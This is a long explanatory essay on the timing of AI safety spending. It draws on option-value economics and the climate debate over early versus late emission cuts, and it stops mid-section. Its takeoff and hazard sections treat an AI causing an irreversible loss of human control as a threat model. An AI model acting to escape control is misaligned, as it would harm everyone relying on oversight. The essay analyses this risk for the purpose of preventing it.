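# When to do AI safety work: early, or after the risks are visible

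## The timing question and its terms

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through misuse, through accident or because people lose control of a system they have built. It includes technical research, the training of specialists, law, and limits on how quickly companies build stronger systems. This work requires money, time and computing power, all of which are scarce. The timing question for its funders is how much of these resources to use before anyone can observe the danger and how much to keep for later, when more is known.

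A foundation faces this choice when it decides whether to spend its endowment this year or invest it. A government faces it when it considers a law against harms that nobody has yet recorded. Inside an AI laboratory, the scarce resource is mostly *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power they need. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that gives half its compute to making models stronger, 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research. Any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses.

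*Front-loading* means spending a larger share of the total safety effort early, before the danger is visible. *Deferral* means saving resources for later, when more is known. Neither term implies anything about the size of the total, so someone who thinks the world spends far too little on AI safety can still favour deferral.

### Four kinds of effort

"Effort" includes direct work, general capacity, institutions and law, and restraints on development. The best time for each may differ, partly because we would lose much more on some than on others if the danger turned out to be small.

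*Direct work* is work on a specific danger, such as research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) or testing models for dangerous behaviour. If the danger proves small, the compute and some years of specialists' careers are lost. Opinions differ on how much of the work's value lasts. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, counts laboratories' safety research among the investments that keep their value whenever advanced AI arrives. Language models largely drafted the study, and RAND staff checked it. The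 two views conflict less than they seem to, because Ord was thinking of a danger 25 to 35 years off, while the RAND study concerns laboratories that already have powerful models to test.

*General capacity* is money, trained people, institutions and influence that can later be turned to whichever problem proves real. Examples include a fellowship for young researchers and an unspent endowment. Of the four, this is the one where a mistake probably does the least harm. Sarma and colleagues expect technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems to be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or in 2050. Ord notes that money earning a real return of a few percent a year can buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Over short periods the gain is small. At 3 percent, $100 million becomes about $106 million in two years, so a foundation that defers spending for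 only a year or two is relying mainly on learning something useful in the meantime. Building capacity early still has drawbacks. The same people could have worked on present problems, and Ord warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or become more likely to collapse.

*Institutions and law* are the public bodies and rules with authority over AI, such as an inspectorate, a duty to report test results or an agreement between states. A premature or badly designed rule does harm that is hard to see. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large incumbents over start-ups, barriers to open-source development, and limits that cripple defensive uses of current AI tools. They add that such a rule also discourages people from pursuing some research, and no one can count that loss. They raise these harms in response to the common argument that being underprepared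 is worse than being overprepared. They point out that, taken to its extreme, this argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

*Restraints on AI development* limit how fast or how far developers advance. They range from one company holding back one model to an international halt. Anthropic, a leading AI company, disclosed in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run, a restraint at the mild end of this range (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

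If the danger is small, restraint is likely to cause the greatest loss of the four, because the loss includes everything the delayed systems would have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On that view, people would die because of a needless year of delay. Gan estimates a narrower loss. In his scenario, when a laboratory does safety research first and resumes development afterwards, its customers lose between 4 and 13 percent of the value of its services over five years, and they lose less when there is better evidence that safety research works. The estimate excludes what a country would lose if a rival overtook it. It also matters whose losses are counted. *Optimal Timing for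 Superintelligence*, a working paper, considers only people who already exist, and sets aside the separate aim of minimising existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Amodei wants slower progress but opposes a halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree partly about how much safety work people would need to do in the extra time. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. Restraint differs from the other three in that much of its value depends on what people do with them while it lasts.

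The four do not all need the same date. Ord recommended building general capacity early and leaving most direct work until later, except for research that helps establish whether a risk is credible.

### Takeoff

How much time people will have to react depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. The reason to expect a takeoff is a feedback loop in which models that can do AI research speed up the development of their successors, which are then better at that research.

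Terms like "fast takeoff" can mislead because writers measure takeoff differently. Sarma and colleagues contrast two measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, measures economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year span before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. The two measures can give different results if capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while the wider economy barely changes.

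For decisions about safety effort, three scenarios matter most.

- **Fast takeoff** lasts weeks or months. Much of it could happen inside a laboratory before the company releases anything, and outsiders might learn of it only afterwards. A safety measure that takes a year to prepare is useful only if someone started on it beforehand.

- **Slow takeoff** lasts years, with visible problems on the way. AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, and developers release each generation before the next big advance. At the far end of this scenario is the view that hardware, data or missing ideas will hold progress back, leaving a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI that is superintelligent.

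- **Slow-then-accelerating takeoff** looks like the slow scenario for most of its length. Gan's model is an example. It runs for 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On a capability scale from 0 to 1, his equations give about 0.1 after six months and about 0.3 after twelve. The whole upper half of the scale takes the last three months. An observer who drew a straight line through the first year would expect the end nearly two years too late.

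That curve follows from assuming that compute doubles every six months and that the strongest model does research ten times as fast as the first one with the same compute. Together, these assumptions raise the speed of research 28-fold over the 18 months. Gan took the length of the takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the other numbers for illustration, so the model shows how such a takeoff could unfold but doesn't show that it will.

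### Hazard, by time and by step

Comparing an early date with a late one requires a measure of danger per unit of time. *Hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), which is less than H because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

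A probability can also be converted into a cumulative hazard. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Gan's scenario spreads that total very unevenly over the 18 months, with the monthly hazard rising from 0.0047 to 1.20. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and 1.20 sustained for one month means a probability of about 70 percent. Many people think the danger is far smaller, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent.

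Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models. The risk can also change in Gan's model, where knowledge from safety research lowers the hazard of every later model.

Hazard has two sources, and delay affects them differently. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the distinction familiar. *State hazard* is danger that builds up the longer a model is in operation. An EA Forum entry, *State vs. step risk*, uses asteroids as an example. If nobody deflects them, a large impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because the exposure lasts a year longer. For a model in use at a state hazard of 0.01 a month, the risk is 11 percent over one year and 21 percent over two.

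*Step hazard* is danger that comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Suppose a laboratory makes ten advances and each adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. The total is 0.20, a probability of about 18 percent, whether the ten advances take one year or five.

If the laboratory faces both state and step hazards and makes its ten advances in a single year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 plus 0.20, or 0.32, and the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent. If it spreads the advances over two years, the state hazard doubles, raising the total to 0.44 and the probability to 36 percent. In this example, safety work during those two years would have to reduce the hazards by a little more than a quarter on average just to bring the probability back to 27 percent. A complete pause stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the models already in use keep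 adding state hazard.

### Two opposed intuitions

When Ord wrote in 2014, surveyed experts put even odds on human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. By December 2026, AI was speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Largely because of METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Ord maintains in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence is too limited for anyone to say precisely when AI will transform the world.

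One intuition is that early work is badly aimed. Ord calls the problem *nearsightedness*, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its shape, its likelihood or the best way to act on it. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that AI was not the most critical risk, that self-improvement was not the critical part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more than technique. She would have achieved more by waiting, though she could not have known that at the time. The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar case for waiting on AI risk in particular. A second EA Forum entry, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, adds that only people alive now can deal with near-term risks, whereas later people can deal with later ones.

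The opposite intuition is that work started late may finish too late. Every piece of work has a *lead time*, the time between starting it and having its result in use, and money cannot always shorten it. Research programmes and the training of specialists both take years. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control, so nobody could apply its lessons afterwards. Some heads of leading laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on such a schedule, and take this as a reason to begin immediately with whatever people can finish soonest.

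## The option value of waiting and two kinds of irreversibility

Estimating the value of being able to wait helps to weigh the risk of badly aimed early work against the risk of finishing too late. Economists have made such estimates since the 1970s for forests, factories and pollution. They start with *sunk costs*, which are money that can't be recovered once spent. Much safety spending is sunk, including what a laboratory spends on compute to study a danger that turns out not to exist.

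Business schools teach that a firm should invest in a project when the present value of its expected income is at least equal to its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why that rule fails when the firm can't recover the cost and could invest later instead. In Pindyck's example, a firm can build a widget factory for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income has a present value of $1,100, so building now brings an expected profit of $300.

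The firm could also wait a year and build only if the price goes up. It would give up the first year's sales, and half the time it would build nothing. Even so, this plan is worth $386 in today's money, because the firm would never pay $800 for a factory worth $550.

A firm that could build a factory but hasn't yet is in much the same position as the holder of a *call option*, a right to buy a share later at an agreed price. The holder gains if the share rises and can walk away if it falls. Economists call the firm's version a *real option*. Building at once "kills" this option, as Pindyck puts it, so the full cost of building now is $800 plus the $386 that the option was worth. The total, $1,186, is more than the factory's expected income. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, which means the expected income has to be about 1.7 times the cost.

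This higher bar applies only to a firm that can wait. If the firm had to build today or never, it should build, because an expected profit of $300 is better than nothing. Pindyck's examples of firms that can't wait long include one whose patent is about to expire and one whose rival is about to enter a market big enough for only one of them.

### Forests before factories

Economists first used this reasoning to argue for protecting nature, and later to explain why firms should delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. People who preserve the area this year can still develop it next year, but they can't turn a developed area back into wilderness. Anyone who compares only the expected benefits, and ignores that they will know more next year, undervalues preservation.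 Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

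Avinash Dixit and Pindyck brought the idea to a wide audience in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, which deals mainly with firms. For a firm, the irreversible act is spending, so the logic favours delaying it. In general, the logic favours postponing whichever act is hard to undo, and people often disagree about which act that is. An opponent of an AI bill may think the law would be hard to undo, while a supporter may think the same of releasing a dangerous model. *Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that people have also used the concept to argue for reducing existential risk, since extinction would close off every later choice.

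Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting and will still be free to decide afterwards. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, pointed out that this is true in both the work on forests and the work on factories.

### False alarms and late starts

The value of waiting depends heavily on how much is lost by acting late. Suppose a safety programme costs C = 100 and, if the danger is real, prevents harm of B = 300. The danger is real with probability p = 0.5. A funder who acts now pays the 100 either way, so the expected value of acting now is 0.5 × 300 − 100 = 50.

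The funder could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is. That avoids spending 100 on a false alarm, but late action may prevent only a fraction r of the harm, called the *recoverable share*. Waiting is then worth p(rB − C).

If late action can prevent as much harm as early action, r = 1 and waiting is worth 0.5 × (300 − 100) = 100, twice as much as acting now. If late action can prevent only half as much, r = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25, half as much as acting now.

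Early action wins when pB − C is greater than p(rB − C). Rearranging the terms gives the rule:

pB(1 − r) > (1 − p)C

The left side is the chance that the danger is real times the harm that late action would fail to prevent. The right side is the chance of a false alarm times the money wasted on one. In the example, the left side is 150(1 − r) and the right side is 50, so they are equal at r = 2/3. The funder should act early if late action could prevent less than two-thirds of the harm, and wait if it could prevent more.

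The rule assumes that late action is still worth its cost. If r is below 1/3, late action would prevent less than 100 worth of harm, so a funder who had waited would do nothing even after learning that the danger was real. Waiting is then worth zero, and acting now is better if pB exceeds C.

The switching point rises with the probability of the danger, from r = 0.5 at p = 0.4 to r = 0.96 at p = 0.9. A funder who is nearly sure of the danger should therefore wait only if late work would be almost as effective as early work.

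The rule favors waiting more when the danger is an unlikely disaster. Take a harm of 3,000 with a probability of 5 percent. The expected harm is still 150, and acting now is still worth 50. But because the harm never occurs in 19 cases out of 20, the switching point falls to r = 0.37. If late action could prevent half of the harm, waiting would be worth 70, more than acting now.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, found the same effect in a model of pollution policy. A government can adopt a $2 billion policy now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year. Waiting is better by $87 million. When he widened the range to $0 and $40, keeping the average at $20, that advantage grew to $506 million. He calls this a "good news principle", because the value of waiting depends on how much society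 would regret its spending if the damage turned out to be low.

The worked example also shows the difference between two terms with similar names. *Quasi-option value*, a term from the work on preserving nature, is the gain from learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's *option value* is how much more the best plan that allows waiting is worth than the better of acting now or never acting. Traeger (2013) showed in *What's the Option?* that the two can differ, although Fisher had treated them as equivalent.

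At r = 0.5, for instance, a funder who waited and learned nothing would not act, because late action would cost 100 and prevent an expected harm of only 75. Learning raises the value of waiting from zero to 25, so the quasi-option value is 25. The option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense is zero, because acting now is worth 50 and the funder wouldn't use the freedom to wait. Delaying can therefore be a mistake even when it would bring useful information.

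### A small payment now

The funder could also spend 10 now on preparation that raises r from 0.5 to 0.9, and spend the other 100 only if the danger proves real. This plan is worth 0.5 × (270 − 100) − 10 = 75, more than either acting now or waiting without preparing.

| Plan, if r starts at 0.5 | Spent now | Spent later if the danger is real | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the whole programme now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
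| Wait | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Prepare, then wait | 10 | 100 | 75 |

In financial terms, the funder buys an option instead of exercising one. The 10 might pay for a small trained team and a rehearsed plan, so that a large programme could start within weeks of a warning. Raising r by 0.4 saves 120 if the danger is real and 60 on average, which is a good return on 10.

The result depends on these numbers. Preparation that raises r to 0.9 beats acting now only if it costs less than 35. If it costs 10, it has to raise r above 0.73. Preparation that saves little time can therefore be worse than starting the programme now.

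In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), an investor at Omega Venture Partners, analyses a similar choice for firms adopting AI: deploy a system in full, run a limited pilot, or wait for better models. The pilot earns no operating income, but it teaches the firm things about its data and staff that waiting would not. In the model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost. High uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot. Tewari also considers the advice to "start small" incomplete unless the capability carries over to the full-scale system. Similarly, practising safety work on today's models raises r only if the practice carries over to the models that prove dangerous.

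Tewari also repeats a caution from management research that a project in stages is not automatically a real option. It is one only if the government can still choose later whether to continue, and if the loss from stopping is limited. If no minister would dare to close a pilot programme, funding the pilot in effect commits the government to a large programme.

Another possibility is to do part of the job now, and the reason to wait is weaker for cheaper measures. In a version of his pollution model, Pindyck lets the government choose the size of a single permanent cut, with each additional ton costing more to eliminate than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million if the first ton costs $4,000, but an immediate partial cut is better by $76 million if every ton costs $3,000 less.

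### Sunk spending and lasting damage

In the worked example, the spending is irreversible and the harm is partly irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, described how these two kinds of irreversibility conflict in environmental policy. A power company that has to install equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. Damage to an ecosystem can be permanent, which is a reason to act now. Pindyck calls the avoided damage a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

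*What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck, 2020) gives a later example, in which the choice between acting now and waiting depends on how much carbon dioxide leaves the air. Society can spend 6 percent of GDP on cutting emissions now and then decide again in 40 years. By then it will know whether carbon dioxide in the air is harmless or damaging, which are equally likely. If half of today's emissions leave the air in the meantime, acting now reduces the expected loss by 4.5 percent of GDP, which is less than the cost, so waiting is better. If none leave, acting now reduces the expected loss by 7.5 percent and is the better choice. If none leave but cutting emissions costs 8 percent, the two choices are about equally good.

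Pindyck invented these numbers to illustrate the conflict. He declines to say which irreversibility is more important in reality, because nobody knows enough about the costs or the damage. Theory doesn't settle the question either. His 1998 paper describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. If the policy has no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start, but if part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can be a reason to pollute either more or less.

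The balance between acting early and waiting differs between kinds of AI safety work because some losses are easier to recover than others. Suppose the funder in the worked example could recover half of its 100 after a false alarm. The expected waste would fall from 50 to 25, and the switching point would rise from r = 0.67 to r = 0.83, so early action would be the better choice in more cases. Investment in general capacity can be recovered in this way. The losses from a pause in development are only partly recoverable, because a company can lift the pause whenever it likes but its customers can't get back what they missed in the meantime.

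Pindyck finds a similar shift in his 2001 model, where the case for waiting weakens if the government can recover some of the policy's cost. Waiting is better by $87 million if the cost is fully sunk, but adopting the policy now is better by $98 million if the government can recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy after ten years.

The worked example leaves out another reason to act early, because it treats a loss of 300 as exactly three times as bad as a loss of 100. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a very bad outcome, which is why they insure their houses. Pindyck adds that damage often rises faster than its cause. In his illustration, 2°C of warming costs 4 percent of GDP, 4°C costs 14 percent and 8°C costs 40 percent. A one-in-four chance of 8°C therefore has an expected loss of 10 percent, compared with 4 percent for a certain rise of 2°C, even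 though the average warming is the same.

This *insurance value* works against the good news principle, but Pindyck admits that the ignorance that makes insurance valuable also prevents anyone from measuring its value precisely.

### When waiting for information makes sense

Expecting to know more later is a good reason to defer AI safety work if the choice stays open and the information arrives before the harm does.

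Whether a choice stays open is usually a matter of degree. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time is linear. Anyone who calls a harm irreversible should therefore say how much of it later action could still prevent or repair, and what that would take. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that delaying an action often reduces its benefits gradually, and sometimes means missing an important window altogether.

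Information is useful only if it could change the decision. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement for such value, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. Years of research don't guarantee that people will learn what they need to know. According to Pindyck, uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide grew between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the UN's climate panel.

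How much people learn can also depend on whether they act or wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) note in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* that the case for controlling a pollutant early is stronger if people would learn most by trying to control it, and weaker if they would learn most by leaving it uncontrolled and watching. A laboratory probably has to try a safety method to learn whether it works.

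The worked example favors waiting because it assumes the funder always finds out about a real danger. If the evidence revealed real dangers only 80 percent of the time, waiting would be worth a fifth less, and the switching point would move from r = 0.67 to r = 0.75.

Correct information can also arrive too late. If a safety measure takes two years to build and the harm is five years away, anything the funder learns after the third year comes too late to protect against that harm in full. To finish in time, the funder has to start by a date that may be long before the harm occurs.

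Waiting may still make sense before that date. Fisher and Hanemann examine damage that becomes permanent only after a delay, so that people have some time to learn and then act. They find that the prospect of learning can strengthen or weaken the case for acting at once in that case, depending on whether people could make more use of new information after acting or after waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, similarly finds that uncertainty favours keeping options open if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility.

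### Harm that nobody can recover

Some harms become permanent if people act too late. Fisher and Hanemann considered polluted lakes. When nutrients from sewage flow into a lake, algae multiply and trout decline. If people stop the pollution early enough, the trout may recover after some years. If they stop it later, another species may have replaced the trout, which then never return, even when the water is almost clean again.

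Fisher and Hanemann call a period *critical* if failing to act during it means that acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever people learn. If people fail to act, information that arrives afterwards has no economic value, because it cannot change any decision. Whether a period is critical depends on values as well as biology. If people care very little about trout, the extinction of trout does not by itself make a period critical. When a period is critical, the prospect of learning more is a reason to act during it, because people who control the pollution can stop if they find that it was harmless, but for people who wait, starting later would not be worthwhile.

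The loss of human control in Gan's model would be a harm of this kind, so r = 0 in the worked example. A funder who waits may learn that the danger is real, but by then can do nothing about it, so waiting is worth no more than never acting.

This removes the higher bar for early spending, but the programme must still prevent more expected harm than it costs, so pB must exceed C. With B = 300 and p = 0.5, the funder should pay at most 150. If the danger has only a 1 percent chance of being real, the funder should pay at most 3, even though the harm would be just as permanent.

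The programme also has to work. The nearsightedness Ord describes is a problem here, because early work is no better aimed when the harm is permanent. If a programme against a distant danger has only an even chance of addressing the right problem, its maximum value falls from 150 to 75. If it costs 100, it is then a bad investment, even though r = 0.

The harm of human extinction enormously raises the limit on what is worth spending to prevent it, but it doesn't justify every expense regardless of the probability. The value of the next million depends on how much it lowers the probability of extinction, and the same million might lower it more if spent on a different risk or a better method. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, raises a similar question about climate thresholds whose location nobody knows. He accepts that they may justify a "precautionary" policy of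 earlier and stronger intervention, but asks how precautionary it should be, and whether countries should cut their emissions to 1930 levels.

Even if r = 0 today, the funder may do better to prepare and wait than to run the full programme now, because preparation could raise r. If spending 10 today would raise r to 0.9, preparing and then waiting would be worth 75, compared with 50 for the full programme. If it would raise r only to 0.5, that plan would be worth 15, and the funder should run the full programme now.

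## The climate debate over cutting emissions early or late

In the 1990s, climate scientists and economists argued over whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions early or late. Governments had agreed in 1992 to stabilise the concentration of these gases in the air at a safe level, but had not decided what level was safe. In 1990 the air held 354 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with about 280 before industrialisation. Much of the argument concerned ceilings between 450 and 650 ppm.

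Carbon dioxide accumulates, so its final concentration depends mostly on total emissions, and many different emission paths lead to the same level. The UN's climate panel had published a set of example paths, and some readers concluded from them that emissions had to fall immediately. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew up other paths, on which emissions stay close to business as usual at first and fall steeply later. They argued that these paths could reach the same concentrations for less money.

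### Four reasons to cut later

Tom Wigley is a climate scientist, and his two co-authors are economists. Their paper contained no economic modelling, as Wigley pointed out. The three of them and Howard Gruenspecht provided some in a chapter of *Climate Change* (1996), a workshop volume edited by Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues.

One reason to cut later was that capital turns over slowly. Power stations and houses last for decades, and their owners chose them with particular fuel prices in mind. Scrapping a working coal station wastes its remaining life. If the world waits until the station wears out, it pays only the difference in price between a clean replacement and a dirty one.

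Technical progress was another reason to delay cuts. Solar power, biomass and energy efficiency had already become much cheaper, and the economists expected further gains if research continued. Cutting emissions would then cost less with the technology of 2020 than with that of 1996.

They also pointed to the return on money not yet spent. Suppose that removing a ton of carbon costs $100 in any year and that investments earn 5 percent. Someone who wants to remove the ton in 2020 then needs to set aside only $31 in 1996.

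The remaining reason is that oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon people emit, and they have longer to absorb an early ton than a late one. *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (Tol, 1998) gives a simplified illustration in which a ton emitted in the first decade counts as 0.16 tons towards the final total, and a ton emitted a century later counts as 0.56. The world can therefore emit somewhat more overall if it emits early.

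The economists tested the value of flexible timing on a proposal for rich countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000 and cut a further 20 percent by 2010. Being free to choose both when and in which country to make each cut lowered the cost by more than 80 percent on average across four models. Being free to choose only the country saved well over half the cost, so flexible timing contributed less than flexible location.

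Neither Wigley nor the economists recommended doing nothing. Aldersey-Williams (1998), in *Prescott's Earth-saving policy doesn't hold up*, quotes Wigley's warning that the results did not support a "wait-and-see" policy. The economists added that the amount the world may emit is finite, so nobody can defer cuts forever. In their example, the limit was tight enough that some cuts had to start early.

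### Inertia and an unknown ceiling

Michael Grubb, an energy researcher in London, answered these arguments in the same volume. He replied that owners are always replacing some of their capital, so waiting would mean missing chances to build cleaner power stations. On the deferred path to 550 ppm, annual emissions rise over 40 years from just under 7 billion tons of carbon to about 11 billion, and then have to fall. Grubb reckoned that the world would first build at least as much new fossil-fuel equipment as it already had, and then have to replace the additional equipment with carbon-free sources.

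Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put numbers on this inertia. Their model looks for the cheapest path that stays under a ceiling. The cost in any year grows with

x² + D²A²

where x is the fraction by which the world has cut its emissions, and A is the increase in that fraction during the year. The x² is the price of running a cleaner economy, and D²A² is the price of changing over to it. D is a number of years that measures how slowly the energy system changes. Because A is squared, haste is expensive. Leaving interest and growth aside, making the same cut in half the time doubles the total cost of changing over.

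Earlier models behaved roughly as if D were 20 years, a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and his co-authors thought this was much too short. New energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual use, and roads and buildings can shape emissions for even longer. They ran the model with D set to 20 years and then to 50.

The table gives their results at a discount rate of 3 percent, the yearly rate at which the model marks down future costs. The cuts are relative to business as usual, and the cost of delay is the increase in total cost if cuts start in 2020 instead of 1997.

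| Ceiling | Best cut in 2020, D = 20 | Best cut in 2020, D = 50 | Cost of delay, D = 20 | Cost of delay, D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 23% | 24% | +25% | +70% |
| 550 ppm, known from the start | 5% | 7% | +3% | +10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, equally likely, known in 2020 | 12% | 14% | – | – |

If everyone knows that the ceiling is 550 ppm, deferring emissions cuts does little harm. Ha-Duong and colleagues could reproduce the 1996 result by assuming low inertia, a 5 percent discount rate and a known ceiling of 500 ppm. The two camps disagreed about which assumptions were realistic.

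Nobody knew the ceiling, so the bottom row is closest to the real problem. The three possible ceilings average 550 ppm, yet the best cut in 2020 is at least twice as large as for a known ceiling of 550. This is because early cuts waste some money if the ceiling turns out to be 650 ppm, but it is more expensive for a world that did little to change over in a hurry if the ceiling turns out to be 450. Learning the ceiling later strengthens the case for early cuts. With D at 50 years, learning it in 2035 instead of 2020 raises the best cut in 2020 from 14 to 21 percent, almost as large as the best cut for a known ceiling of 450.

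Part of this caution comes from the model's rule that concentrations may never exceed the ceiling, whatever the cost. The planner therefore has to keep 450 ppm achievable until new evidence rules it out. A planner who could accept 460 ppm and slightly more damage would probably cut less at the start.

Grubb made the same point with a rough example. If the world followed the deferred path to 550 ppm until 2020 and then found that it had to stay below 450, it would have to dismantle or convert more than two-thirds of its carbon-based infrastructure within 30 years. Azar (1998) concluded in *The timing of CO2 emissions reductions* that nobody can judge the arguments for delay without discussing the ceiling on CO2 concentration. A low ceiling makes early effort necessary, while a ceiling of 650 ppm requires little effort for a couple of decades.

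People who underestimate inertia may also repeat the delay. Ha-Duong and colleagues described this trap in a reply to one of the journal's referees. People pick a reasonable ceiling, assume the economy can change quickly, and conclude they need to do very little for ten years. Damage lags emissions by decades, so after ten years everything still looks fine, and they reason the same way again.

### Where cheaper technology comes from

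The models behind the case for deferral assumed that clean technology gets cheaper whether or not anyone buys it. According to Grubb, economists who work on technology had abandoned this idea decades earlier. Companies do most of the research, and they do it where they expect customers. The cost of wind power fell by about two-thirds during the 1980s, after California created an artificial market for it. Central European engineers developed hydrocarbon refrigeration in the 1930s, but CFC refrigerators took over the market, and the older technology hardly advanced until the phase-out of CFCs revived it.

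If technological progress depends on sales, waiting for progress delays it. De Groot (2001), in *On the Optimal Timing of Reductions of CO2 Emissions*, cites estimates that the cost of an energy-saving technology falls by roughly 10 to 20 percent each time installed capacity doubles. At 20 percent, capacity must grow about ninefold to halve the cost, and at 10 percent it must grow nearly a hundredfold. A small country can wait while others pay for that expansion, but if every country waits, the expansion won't happen.

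This argument is weaker than it appears, because learning by doing also makes later cuts cheaper, which is a reason to delay more of them. Tol found that even with learning by doing, the cheapest path of cuts usually starts low and rises, although it started above zero in all his examples. *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, by Schwoon and Tol, combined learning by doing with inertia and found that learning then had little effect on the best early cut, and might even reduce it. Richels and his co-authors had also warned that faster innovation in energy might slow innovation in the rest of the economy.

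Both camps wanted early research and development. Richels and his co-authors expected costs to fall only with a "sustained commitment" to it, and Grubb wanted it alongside incentives for companies to buy cleaner equipment. In Tol's calculations, developing technology in the early decades was very important in every case. The two camps disagreed about how much clean equipment the world should install while it was still expensive.

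Tol also asked whether later governments would carry out the plan. The cheapest path usually leaves later generations with higher costs relative to their income. By then, cutting emissions costs more than before, but the damage from climate change is much the same, so they have a reason to relax the ceiling. Grubb similarly doubted that governments that had put off action for two decades would then impose drastic cuts. The path with the lowest calculated cost may therefore fail to meet the ceiling.

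### When permanent emissions justify extra early cuts

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the reasoning that Arrow and Fisher applied to wilderness seems to favour early cuts. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, reached a different result. He weighed the risk of emitting too much against the risk of buying too much equipment to control emissions, and in his calculations the sunk cost of the equipment had the stronger effect.

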